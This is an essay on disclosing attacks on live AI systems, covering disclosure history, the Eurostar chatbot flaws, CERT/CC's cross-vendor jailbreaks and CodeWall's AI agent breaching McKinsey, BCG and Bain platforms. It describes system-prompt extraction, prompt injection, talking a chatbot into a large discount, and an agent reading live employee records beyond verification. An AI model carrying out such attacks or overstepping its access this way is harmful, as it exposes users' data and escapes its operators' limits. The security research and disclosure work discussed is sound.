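# Publishing attacks on companies' live AI systems: permission, disclosure, naming and harm

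## What an attack on a live AI system is, and how disclosure came to work

An attack on a live AI system is an attempt to make an AI product or service misbehave while it is serving real users or handling real data or money. Security firms, academics and curious customers attack chatbots and other AI tools, and many publish what they find, often naming the company. Publication can warn the public and push the company to fix the problem, but it can also give criminals a working method. People in computer security have argued over this trade-off since the late 1980s, and AI researchers now work with customs that grew out of that argument.

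A small case shows most of the difficulties. On 11 June 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, about the chatbot on its website. Nobody had commissioned the work. The firm came across the problems in routine testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the chatbot's filters checked only part of each conversation, so an outsider could get round them and extract the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. An outsider could also make the chat window run web code it was not meant to run. Eurostar replied that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to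 read other people's conversations.

Even a finding this modest can hurt several parties. If an attacker's code ran in another customer's chat window, that customer could lose data, and the chatbot could leak more if it later handled bookings. The deployer, the company that uses a model in its own product, can lose money or be embarrassed. TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear* describes how a customer of the parcel firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and to recommend better delivery firms. The developer, the company that makes the underlying model, may be blamed for a fault in the deployer's code.

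Other companies may have the same flaw without knowing it. Researchers at the news site Cybernews tricked the chatbot of Yellow.ai, a chatbot supplier, into producing malicious code. They could not tell whether Yellow.ai's clients, which include Sony and Domino's, were exposed in the same way, according to CX Today's *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*.

The finder, the person or team that discovers the flaw, also runs a risk. Eurostar did not answer Pen Test Partners' first email or the follow-up a week later. The firm then sent a private message on LinkedIn, and by the firm's account, a Eurostar security executive suggested that the firm's persistence could look like blackmail. SiliconANGLE reported that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

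### Three kinds of finding

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, broadly defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. "Vulnerability" is a narrower term, which the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), ties to violations of a security policy. In plain terms, it means a flaw that an attacker can use to break in, steal or disrupt. Neither word implies that anyone has been harmed, and Longpre and colleagues use "incident" for cases where someone has. Eurostar's chatbot had flaws, which were arguably vulnerabilities, but no known incident.

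People use "hacking a chatbot" loosely for three different things. The first is jailbreaking, which means using a prompting technique to get a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, described two jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other worked on seven. CERT/CC considered them of low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get material on weapons, phishing or malware. A jailbreak need not leak any customer's data. The people at risk are those the jailbreaker goes on to harm, who may never have used the service.

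A different failure occurs when someone tricks an AI product into leaking information it holds or taking an action. One common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads and the system follows them. Cybernews found a weakness of this general sort in a Lenovo chatbot, and one industry executive said it could have let attackers reach customer data and internal systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

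Persuasion alone can be enough to attack a live system. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa relays a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to grant discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to give them a coupon code for 80% off, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which was cancelled. The severity of such a finding depends largely on what the company has connected the model to, since a trick that gets a rude poem out of one chatbot might get customer records out of another.

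Another kind of attack targets the ordinary software around a model. Most of the flaws Pen Test Partners found were of this kind. A web developer with no experience of language models could have spotted the incomplete message checks, the conversation numbers that the server accepted without verifying, and the unsafe display of web code. The leaked system prompt belongs with the attacks that trick the product, so a report on one chatbot can include more than one kind of attack.

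How an attack is classified matters because different staff fix each kind and different channels often receive the reports. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its programme for security reports, and directs content violations elsewhere. Companies also dispute the classification. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose service was on both of CERT/CC's lists, replied that the problem was "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, though it promised to keep improving the model's protections.

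### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

The customs for handling such reports go back to November 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Within days, Scherlis and Squires, who had worked on the response, wrote to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to propose a team that would staff a desk around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. The agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, with its coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. In its December announcement, DARPA (1988) said the team was needed because no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. The team was to be a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, with a network of contacts in industry, government and the research sites.

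Even with a place to send reports, the question of when to tell the public remained open. During the 1990s hackers and technologists pressed for full disclosure, the open publication of vulnerabilities. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, say this practice helped turn a fringe subculture into a profession. Mailing lists such as BugTraq carried the bulletins, and their founders wanted to get early information to the administrators who had to defend systems, according to eWeek's *When to Shed Light*.

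Attackers could read the same lists. Martin (2000), in *Security Disclosures*, described large numbers of mostly unskilled people who used published tools to break into systems and deface web pages. Critics of full disclosure had complained about this for months with little evidence, and Martin supplied data from BugTraq's archives and the site Attrition's records. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* conceded the point but opposed giving up full disclosure, arguing that many vendors (the companies responsible for a fix) would ignore security without the threat of publication.

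A later figure supports the worry about speed. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report by the security firm Rapid7, which found that attacks on victims began less than a day after disclosure for more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities. Because the figure covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, it shows how little time defenders can have before an attack, but not how often disclosure leads to one.

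Coordinated disclosure is the compromise that came out of this. The table sets it beside its rivals, following the definitions in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*

| Approach | Who controls the timing | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | The vendor, sometimes through a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Full disclosure | The finder, who gives the vendor less than a day's notice or none | Everything at once, including a working example of the attack |
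| "Responsible" disclosure | The finder, who sets a timeline and expects the vendor to adapt | Some or all of the detail once the time is up |
| Coordinated disclosure | Finder and vendor together, sometimes through CERT/CC | A joint notice, typically without the working example |

CERT/CC prefers the last of these. It considers the word "responsible" too vague, since the goal should be a fix for users and just telling the vendor may not produce one. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* advises companies to presume that anyone who has taken the trouble to report a problem probably means well. According to Pen Test Partners, Eurostar's executive presumed bad intent.

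By 2017 the compromise was official doctrine in the United States. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department had written guidelines for companies that wanted a reporting process, a Commerce Department agency had sponsored a guide, and the institute that houses CERT/CC had added its own. ISO/IEC (2014) had already published the first edition of its international standard 29147, which it replaced with a second edition in 2018 and confirmed in 2024. The second edition covers how vendors should receive reports, work with others and publish advisories, the public notices that tell users about a flaw and its remedy. According to its introduction, no single fixed process can suit every case. Its requirements and recommendations are for vendors, so it offers less to the people who report flaws. A revision, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, entered the work programme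 in October 2025 with a scope that extends to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure".

AI researchers came to this settlement late. In *Why I attack* (2024), Carlini recalls that when he turned to machine learning in 2018, almost nobody was using the models he broke, so he notified their authors and published. Lent and colleagues later reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, dated 2019 to 2024, and found that neither advance notice to vendors nor planning to limit harm had become common. They compare much of the field to "gray hat" hackers, who enter systems without permission but with good intentions. Some of those papers may have had no vendor to notify, since Lent and colleagues see the duty as applying mainly to proprietary systems, but this exception applies to fewer cases as commercial products spread.

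### How AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws

Much conventional software runs on machines that its maker does not control, so a fix protects nobody until users install it. A hosted AI system runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can update it for every user at once, as with an ordinary website. Carlini gives this as the reason to wait before publishing an attack, since the vendor can remove the danger altogether during the delay. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they gave OpenAI 90 days before they published.

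Outsiders cannot see how a company repairs its live system. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners wrote that the firm still did not know how Eurostar had fixed the chatbot, "or if they even fully fixed every issue". When a developer has released a model for download, repairing its own copy does not change the copies on other people's machines.

Flaws in a language model are also harder to prove than conventional bugs. A conventional bug tends to produce the same failure each time, but a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on the first run and forbidden help on the second. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes how the organisers of a reporting trial at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 dealt with this problem. They required each report to stick to one topic and to rest on a dataset from Inspect, a testing framework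 from the UK's AI Security Institute. They paid for reports showing that a model had departed from the behaviour promised in its own documentation.

The product itself also varies. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude is available in several versions and modes and through many other companies' products, yet most reporting forms collect little more than the model's name. A finder who gets a chatbot to reveal a secret also has to show that the secret is real, because the model may have made it up. In its reply to CERT/CC, DeepSeek maintained that the "internal parameters" its model had seemed to reveal were hallucinations.

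An ordinary flaw can affect several companies, generally because their products contain the same component, but jailbreaks also work across models that rival developers built separately. CERT/CC's two jailbreaks worked on the different services with almost the same wording, and CERT/CC inferred that many popular systems share a weakness. *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore treats the most general jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bug. If one company fixes its model and lets the finder publish, publication puts its competitors' users at risk.

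When CERT/CC coordinated disclosure of the 2025 jailbreaks, it notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It went public on 25 April, so the first five companies had fifty days and X had seventeen. CERT/CC reported that various vendors had altered their services, although the only company statement in its notice is DeepSeek's. Without a coordinator, the finder must write to each company, because recipients do not pass reports on by default, as Longpre and colleagues note. Their FLARE-AI tool now feeds reports into CERT/CC's system, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

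The most fundamental difference is that some AI flaws have no complete fix. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes this to models being shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes a weakness hard to pin down even when it is easy to exploit. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts software bugs, many of which can be fixed with small code changes, with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier mislabels them. More than a decade of research has brought little progress against adversarial examples.

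People disagree about whether jailbreaks are equally hard to fix. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some defences block a whole class after a few examples. Both claims can be true, since blocking one technique leaves others to find. Research by one of these two researchers found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public methods.

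Carlini concludes that the harder a flaw is to patch, the sooner its finder should publish it. He applied this rule to Glaze, a tool that alters artists' images to keep AI models from learning from them. Had he waited, more artists would have posted images whose protection anyone could later strip.

That reasoning only partly applies to jailbreaks. Artists who learn that Glaze fails can stop relying on it, but reading about a prompt that produced a weapon recipe does not protect the weapon's potential victims. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw that would have let him change other students' enrolment, in a system so old that nobody was left who could fix it. He kept quiet for four years, in part because students had no choice about using the system. The case for publishing therefore depends on both whether the vendor can repair the flaw and whether the people at risk can act on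 the news.

### The decisions a finder faces

The choices come in a rough order, and early ones constrain later ones. A finder first decides whether to attack the live system or a copy of it, and checks what the company's rules, its terms of service and the law allow. Permission may come with conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI and Anthropic require non-disclosure agreements in their bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports of the most dangerous jailbreaks. During the test, the finder decides how far to go. Pen Test Partners, for example, stopped before reaching other customers' conversations.

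Next the finder has to work out whom to tell, and what to do if nobody answers. They then decide when to publish, how much detail to give and whether to name the company. They must also decide how serious to call the flaw. This was hard in the Eurostar case, because the worst consequences would arise only with a more powerful chatbot, which the company had not yet built.

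## Deciding whether to attack a live system or a copy

A finder can often test an AI system without touching anyone else's data. They can build a copy, use their own accounts, or plant a dummy record and try to extract it. They can also ask the company for an invitation to test. Each option makes the test safer but somewhat less realistic, and how much realism is lost depends on where the flaw is.

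| What the finder attacks | What a successful attack proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A replica, such as a downloaded model or a rebuilt version of the product | The model or software can fail in this way, and how often | Whether the company's own filters, settings and connections would stop the attack |
| The live product, from accounts the finder owns | The product fails as customers meet it and, with two accounts, one user can reach another's data | What happens in systems where outsiders cannot open an account |
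| Dummy data planted in the live product | Data can leak by this route | How much real data the same route exposes |
| The live product or a test copy, by invitation | Whatever the agreed scope allows | Anything outside the scope, and how staff would handle an attack they did not expect |
| The live product, uninvited, with real data in reach | A stranger could have done the same | Whether a gentler test would have shown enough |

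A replica works well when the flaw is in a model that anyone can download, because the finder can repeat the attack thousands of times and measure how often it succeeds. It helps little when the flaw comes from how one company built its product. For example, nobody outside Eurostar could have copied the server that accepted unverified conversation numbers.

Some questions are about real-world conditions that no copy can reproduce. Lent and colleagues describe a project that scanned web traffic to learn how the war was affecting Ukraine's critical infrastructure. The researchers took care not to interrupt traffic, let users opt out, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to report problems to the Ukrainian authorities before publishing.

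A live experiment can also go wrong without crashing anything. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a team that submitted flawed code to open-source projects to see whether they would accept it. Neither the team nor its ethics board had noticed that this was research on people. Open-source developers and other researchers judged the work unethical, and the team withdrew its paper.

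### Principles for the choice

The best-known ethical guide for such work is an American one, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, for people who study computers and networks. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth.

The first is respect for persons. People should take part in research voluntarily and understand the risks, and researchers also owe respect to people who are affected without being the target. In an attack on a live chatbot, those people are its users. A finder can rarely ask each of them, so Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues suggest that the company running the service may be able to consent on its customers' behalf. That consent is much of what makes an invited test morally justifiable. In an uninvited test, neither the users nor the company have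 consented.

Under the second principle, beneficence, researchers must systematically assess harms and benefits, and reduce the harms while increasing the benefits. They don't have to remove every risk, because that would rule out much useful work. But they must weigh the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, without counting any benefit to themselves.

Justice, the third principle, concerns who bears the burden of the research. Researchers should choose a target for a reason that comes from the research question, not for convenience. Under the added principle, respect for law and public interest, they should check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for their work. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need a defensible justification and must be ready to accept the consequences.

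*The Menlo Report* is meant for corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, but it proposes no means of enforcement. An American university has an ethics board that can stop a project, whereas a security startup usually answers to its founders and lawyers.

The principles can also conflict. To explain why, Kohno, Acar and Loh, a team of security researchers and a moral philosopher, wrote security versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. They analysed each case twice, once using consequentialist ethics, which is based on an action's results, and once using deontological, or duty-based, ethics, which is based on what people owe one another and which rights an action would violate.

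One dilemma concerns a stolen copy of an AI system. A company uses AI to match applicants with jobs. Many people suspect the system of racial and gender bias, and some think outsiders could manipulate it. Thieves take everything, including the model and every past application, and post it online. A research group downloads the material. Many applicants then ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and the public copies disappear.

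The researchers could now examine the model for bias and weaknesses. They would not identify the applicants in their paper, but would have to store the data afterwards in case the company challenged the results. Should they go ahead?

On the consequentialist analysis, the researchers should do the study. The theft has already harmed the applicants, and if the study leads to a fairer and more secure system, many future users will find jobs they are qualified for. Some of the original applicants will be unhappy that researchers ignored their wishes, but the gains to the much larger group of future users outweigh this. Kohno and colleagues simplify the comparison by assuming that nobody loses out from removing the bias, since any applicant who drops down the list finds another job they want.

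The duty-based analysis reaches the opposite conclusion. The applicants still have the right to privacy they had before the theft, and they have said clearly what they want. Future applicants also have a right to fair treatment, but Kant's ethics forbids using a person merely as a means to someone else's good, so the researchers cannot sacrifice these applicants' privacy to improve future applicants' prospects. The researchers also cannot ask the applicants for consent, because they would have to search the stolen data for the addresses.

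Kohno and colleagues decline to say which answer is right. They designed the case so that the two analyses would clearly disagree, and real cases involve more options and far more uncertainty. They suggest that in practice the researchers might consult the applicants, or even let them lead the decision. More generally, they propose that researchers list everyone a project could affect and what each has at stake, then consider the benefits, harms and rights under every option. Researchers should do this before deciding, and should state their own interest in the outcome, because otherwise they can decide what they want to do and then pick a philosophy that supports it.

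Another group of their scenarios concerns luck. In one, researchers crawl the internet and crash insulin pumps in hospitals. In a variation, the researchers knew that a crawl could crash some kind of machine and went ahead because the results would help them get published, but nothing crashed. Someone who judges actions by their actual results would have to approve, while someone who judges by the likely results might not. Finders who attack live systems routinely report that they caused no disruption, but on the second view that is weak evidence about whether they should have started.

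### CodeWall and McKinsey

CodeWall, a startup with an automated security tester in early preview, ran the most discussed uninvited test of 2026. In February it pointed its AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. Lilli answers questions using the firm's documents and past research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, over 70% of McKinsey's more than 43,000 employees had adopted Lilli, and it handled over 500,000 prompts a month.

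The agent started with no login and no inside knowledge. It found public technical documentation for more than 200 entry points to the system, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 had a SQL injection flaw, a decades-old kind of weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a database. CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the run used $20 in tokens, the units AI companies charge by.

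CodeWall listed what lay within reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the research library that Lilli draws on
- 95 sets of model settings, including the system prompts

The last item made this more than an ordinary database leak, because an attacker who could rewrite the system prompts could have changed the advice Lilli gave to thousands of consultants. CodeWall described this as something an attacker might do and did not claim to have changed anything.

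The agent found the flaw on 28 February 2026 and had documented 27 findings by the end of the day. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's head of security asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the unprotected entry points the same day. CodeWall published its post on 9 March. Price said McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended it and agreed the date.

CodeWall stressed in its post that its agent had "autonomously suggested" McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. But Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to find high-profile organisations that had public disclosure guidelines and met a few other criteria. A person set the terms of the search and CodeWall decided to act on the result, so the company is still responsible for the choice.

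The criteria are open to question. A company's fame has little to do with how badly its staff need protecting, but it does affect how many people will read about the attack. CodeWall also gave a better reason, that a flaw at a firm with McKinsey's money and expertise shows that neither is enough to prevent one. Whether money and expertise can prevent such flaws is a real research question, but it applies equally to plenty of companies that might have agreed to a test.

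### Whether the policy was an invitation

When The Stack asked Price whether he was worried about the law, he replied that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, "which (in our view) counts as explicit authorization" to test within its guidelines. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) similarly described the hack as part of McKinsey's programme on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for companies. But the article also says the programme invites hackers to probe "designated" systems, and gives no evidence that McKinsey had designated Lilli.

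This gap was one of security analyst Edward Kiledjian's main complaints in his opinion piece *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*. He noted that neither CodeWall nor independent reporters had confirmed that Lilli's production systems were in scope. In his view, a disclosure policy does not give outsiders blanket permission to go through a production database.

Kiledjian's reading fits how these policies usually work. A company may publish one simply to tell people who happen to find a flaw where to report it. Few large companies seem to go further and invite people to look for flaws. In June 2026, diostatus (2026) graded the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and put only one in the group that explicitly invites testing, although it graded just 22 of them directly from the text of their policies. Even an explicit invitation has limits, because each company's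 security team publishes its own scope and conditions, according to HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*.

Those conditions can be strict. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the educational publisher McGraw Hill tells researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop and report at once if they come across personal information. McKinsey's conditions may have been looser, but under McGraw Hill's the agent would have had to stop when the first real employee identifier appeared. CodeWall reports that the agent logged "WOW!" at that moment and went on to discover the full scale of the exposure.

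The idea that a policy is an invitation looks even weaker in CodeWall's next case. On 12 March the agent found a way into a data warehouse belonging to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of McKinsey's main rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* again cites the target's disclosure guidelines as the basis for the test. But BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* prohibits researchers from accessing any third party's data, and BCG's safe harbor, its promise not to pursue good-faith researchers, does not cover such data. CodeWall says the warehouse held datasets that BCG had licensed from outside vendors, including 553 million individual job histories. If licensed data counts as a third party's, the policy CodeWall relied on prohibited accessing it.

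Price also said that CodeWall asked McKinsey for safe harbor when it reported the flaw, which suggests that CodeWall did not think the policy had settled the matter. He called McKinsey "very amenable and professional", but a company has good reasons to be pleasant to people who find a serious flaw in its system, and McKinsey's cooperation in March does not amount to permission for the attack in February. On the public evidence, CodeWall had somewhere to report the flaw and could reasonably hope to be treated well, but it has not shown that McKinsey had invited the attack.

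### What the agent reached and what it took

McKinsey told The Stack that it had confirmed the vulnerability promptly and fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorised party.

This contradicts CodeWall less directly than it first seems to. The statement covers client data but not employees' data, such as their search histories, and CodeWall mostly listed what the agent could have read. Kiledjian complained that CodeWall's post did not distinguish, as security professionals do, between what an intruder could reach, what they opened and what they took. The post included no screenshots or other proof of the totals, which might count records the agent retrieved or come from the database's own description of its contents. Kiledjian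 also doubted that CodeWall had given enough detail to support the two-hour claim, though he thought the vulnerability was probably real and serious.

CodeWall maintained that its testing was "verification-only" and limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, establish its scope and impact, and document the evidence. By its own account, however, its agent received live production records and combined two flaws to read individual employees' search histories. In the summary on its *Research & News* page, CodeWall also wrote that what the agent "extracted was worse than we expected", which suggests that the testing went beyond verification.

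Other writers then dropped the distinction. In a later paper on securing AI agents, the consultancy Milliman described the agent "pulling out" 46.5 million messages along with the credentials of 57,000 users. CodeWall had claimed access to 57,000 accounts and had not mentioned taking anyone's credentials. Its post would have been harder to misreport if it had given separate figures for what the agent could reach and what it opened.

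The same uncertainty affects the official-looking records of the case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, logged the test as *Incident 1412*. Its editor explained that the case was an incident rather than an "issue", the database's label for a risk that has not yet materialised, because the report alleged actual unauthorised access to a live production system, with internal data reportedly exposed. The entry lists McKinsey's employees and Lilli's users among those allegedly harmed, and names both CodeWall and McKinsey among the alleged developers and deployers of the AI involved.

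On that reasoning, CodeWall's own test created the incident. If CodeWall had reported the missing logins and stopped, the database would presumably have listed only an issue. The classification is weak evidence of harm, however, because the only report attached to the entry is CodeWall's post. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, has a similar classification in *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, which cites "realized harm". An AI system wrote that reasoning, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

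Besides the McKinsey case, the monitor lists a test by the security firm Wiz on the public code of the data company Snowflake. It added the entry, *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), in August 2026. Security firms that attack live systems with AI agents can expect their demonstrations to be listed alongside real attacks.

### The case for public demonstrations

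Finders have a serious argument for attacking a live system when other tests have failed. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall's uninvited test found it, and McKinsey closed it within about a day of the report, so employees' conversations were no longer exposed.

In April, CodeWall published *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, about the third of the big strategy consultancies. CodeWall's agent had got into the platform in 18 minutes using a password left in a public file. Under the heading "Three for Three", CodeWall argued that conventional security tests are too short and too tied to checklists to catch such flaws. Bain changed the password within a day of the report, and BCG had fixed its own flaw within 48 hours. A general warning that AI platforms might be insecure would probably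 not have led to such quick repairs.

Three out of three is less impressive as a statistic because CodeWall does not say how many companies the agent attacked without finding anything, and a firm that sells security testing has no reason to write those attempts up. CodeWall also only assumed that the consultancies run regular tests, writing that they "almost certainly" do. Still, the series shows that serious flaws can survive at companies that can afford to prevent them.

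Publicity about the McKinsey hack also reached people who might act on it. The Wharton business school included the case in its *Developments in Accountable AI*. Media attention also prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of a security consultancy in Germany, to examine a large organisation's AI assistant, as they describe in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*. They found an administrator's password on an error page and could have used it to read every conversation on the platform. They reported the problems, and the organisation fixed them. The post does not name the organisation.

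This counts for or against public demonstrations depending on how the imitators behave. Rehme and colleagues logged in with the password they had found and used a staff member's live sign-in token to run a sample query, which returned profile data from a directory of millions of accounts. The organisation is better protected as a result, but its employees became part of a test prompted by a news story about someone else's test.

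### Who bears the risk and who gains

The main objection to testing a live system is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the test and may never hear about it. In its post on Bain, CodeWall described a flaw that exposed 9,989 conversations with an AI system, some of them by employees of Bain's clients. CodeWall published several of those employees' questions with the names blacked out, including one about how many customers a company had lost to a competitor, so someone at CodeWall or its agent had to read them. The employees were connected to Bain only through their employers and had no relationship with CodeWall.

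The seller's gains are easier to see. All three posts end by inviting companies to become "design partners" for CodeWall's product. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* observed that the hack "clearly doubles as a calling card". After the McKinsey post, CodeWall fed the response and "engagement analytics" into its agent, then asked which companies were likely to have the same problems. Figures on how many people read or shared a post are much more useful for predicting which victim would attract attention than for finding the next vulnerability.

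Publicity for the finder does not count as a benefit under the Menlo Report's principle of beneficence, so a live test's other benefits have to justify its risks. A commercial motive does not make a finding false, and CodeWall was at least open about what it was selling. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) point out in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* that academics also face pressure to publish, win grants and get tenure, and that these incentives can conflict with ethics.

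A live attack is also getting harder to justify as proof that AI agents are dangerous, because criminals have already proved it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a running list of published reports, had 177 cyberattacks involving AI for 2026 by 17 November, against 80 for the whole of 2025. In 79 of the 2026 cases AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself, compared with 13 the year before. The list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, and its compilers grade some of the evidence as weak. Even so, a company unmoved by these cases is unlikely to need another demonstration that agents are dangerous, but it may need a report of the particular hole in its own system.

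Finding the hole in Lilli was one of two parts of what CodeWall did, and it required the live system or a faithful copy that only McKinsey could have provided. McKinsey had a development environment, which it took offline after the report, but CodeWall does not discuss whether it could have made its point there. A consequentialist could reasonably approve of finding the hole, given how much the employees stood to lose if a criminal got in first. Someone who starts from duties would have few complaints about the earliest steps, since reading public documentation and noticing that some entry points lack a login does not invade anyone's privacy.

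Going on to read live records and employees' search histories is much harder to defend on either view. It invaded the privacy of people who had not consented, and it probably did little to speed up a repair that McKinsey made within a day of receiving a high-level summary. Proof that a stranger could query the production database would have alarmed most security teams, although CodeWall's best defence is that vendors dismiss reports that do not show the full impact, and McKinsey did ask for detailed evidence. If the well-known totals came from the database's metadata, CodeWall could have reported them without opening any messages, and it should have said where they came from.

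## What permission covers: bounty rules, terms of service and law

CodeWall treated McKinsey's disclosure policy as permission to attack, but that policy is only one of several sets of rules that apply to a test. The tester has usually accepted the product's terms of service, may have joined a bug bounty with its own conditions, and must obey the law of at least one country. An act that one set of rules allows can break another, and no single company can waive them all.

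### The company's own rules

Most people who test a chatbot have to accept its terms of service to get an account, and those terms can unintentionally forbid research. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a company's terms may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, such bans could cover a script that sends a chatbot the same jailbreak a thousand times to measure how often it works, even though developers need that evidence.

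The likely penalty is losing the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can end a project, even if it sounds mild next to prosecution, because nobody can study a hosted model without access to it.

A disclosure policy can permit some of what the terms forbid. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, welcomes good-faith researchers in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). They must test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists, and avoid copying out or deleting data, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Taken literally, the "sole purpose" condition is hard to meet for a security startup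 that also hopes to win customers with the result.

A policy can also limit which kinds of flaw count. Longpre and Appel found that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only security flaws. A company might therefore pay for a report of a leaking database but offer no protection to someone who tests whether its chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice.

Bounty programs pay researchers but add conditions. Under Anthropic's rules, hosted on HackerOne, a researcher may not reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or a third party before receiving Anthropic's written confirmation. In the same rules, Anthropic promises to "fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities" and asks only to coordinate the timing. The two commitments are compatible if Anthropic confirms promptly, but otherwise the researcher's right to publish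 depends on the company's consent. Some bounties go further and require confidentiality agreements.

A company gives the clearest permission when it commissions the testing itself. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets outside testers, selects them through an application process and assigns them work, though some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Commissioned testers have little reason to fear a ban or a lawsuit, but the company decides who tests and what they look at, so the arrangement is poorly suited to finding problems the company would rather not examine.

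### What a safe harbor promises

HackerOne has written two standard safe harbors, which its customers can adopt to promise not to pursue good-faith researchers. The older one covers websites, software and other conventional systems. In January 2026 HackerOne added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or getting round its safeguards (HackerOne, 2026).

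A company that adopts the AI version makes three main commitments. It treats good-faith AI research as authorised and takes no legal action over it. It grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the work. It also supports researchers if a third party pursues a claim over research the company authorised. The third commitment is the vaguest, since support could range from writing a letter to paying for a lawyer.

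HackerOne's guidance for customers defines good faith as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, designing the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and using the results mainly to make that class of product or its users safer. IBM (2025) uses almost the same definition for its own safe harbor but also requires the finder to avoid harming IBM. This addition matters because an accurate report of an embarrassing flaw could harm IBM's reputation while helping its customers.

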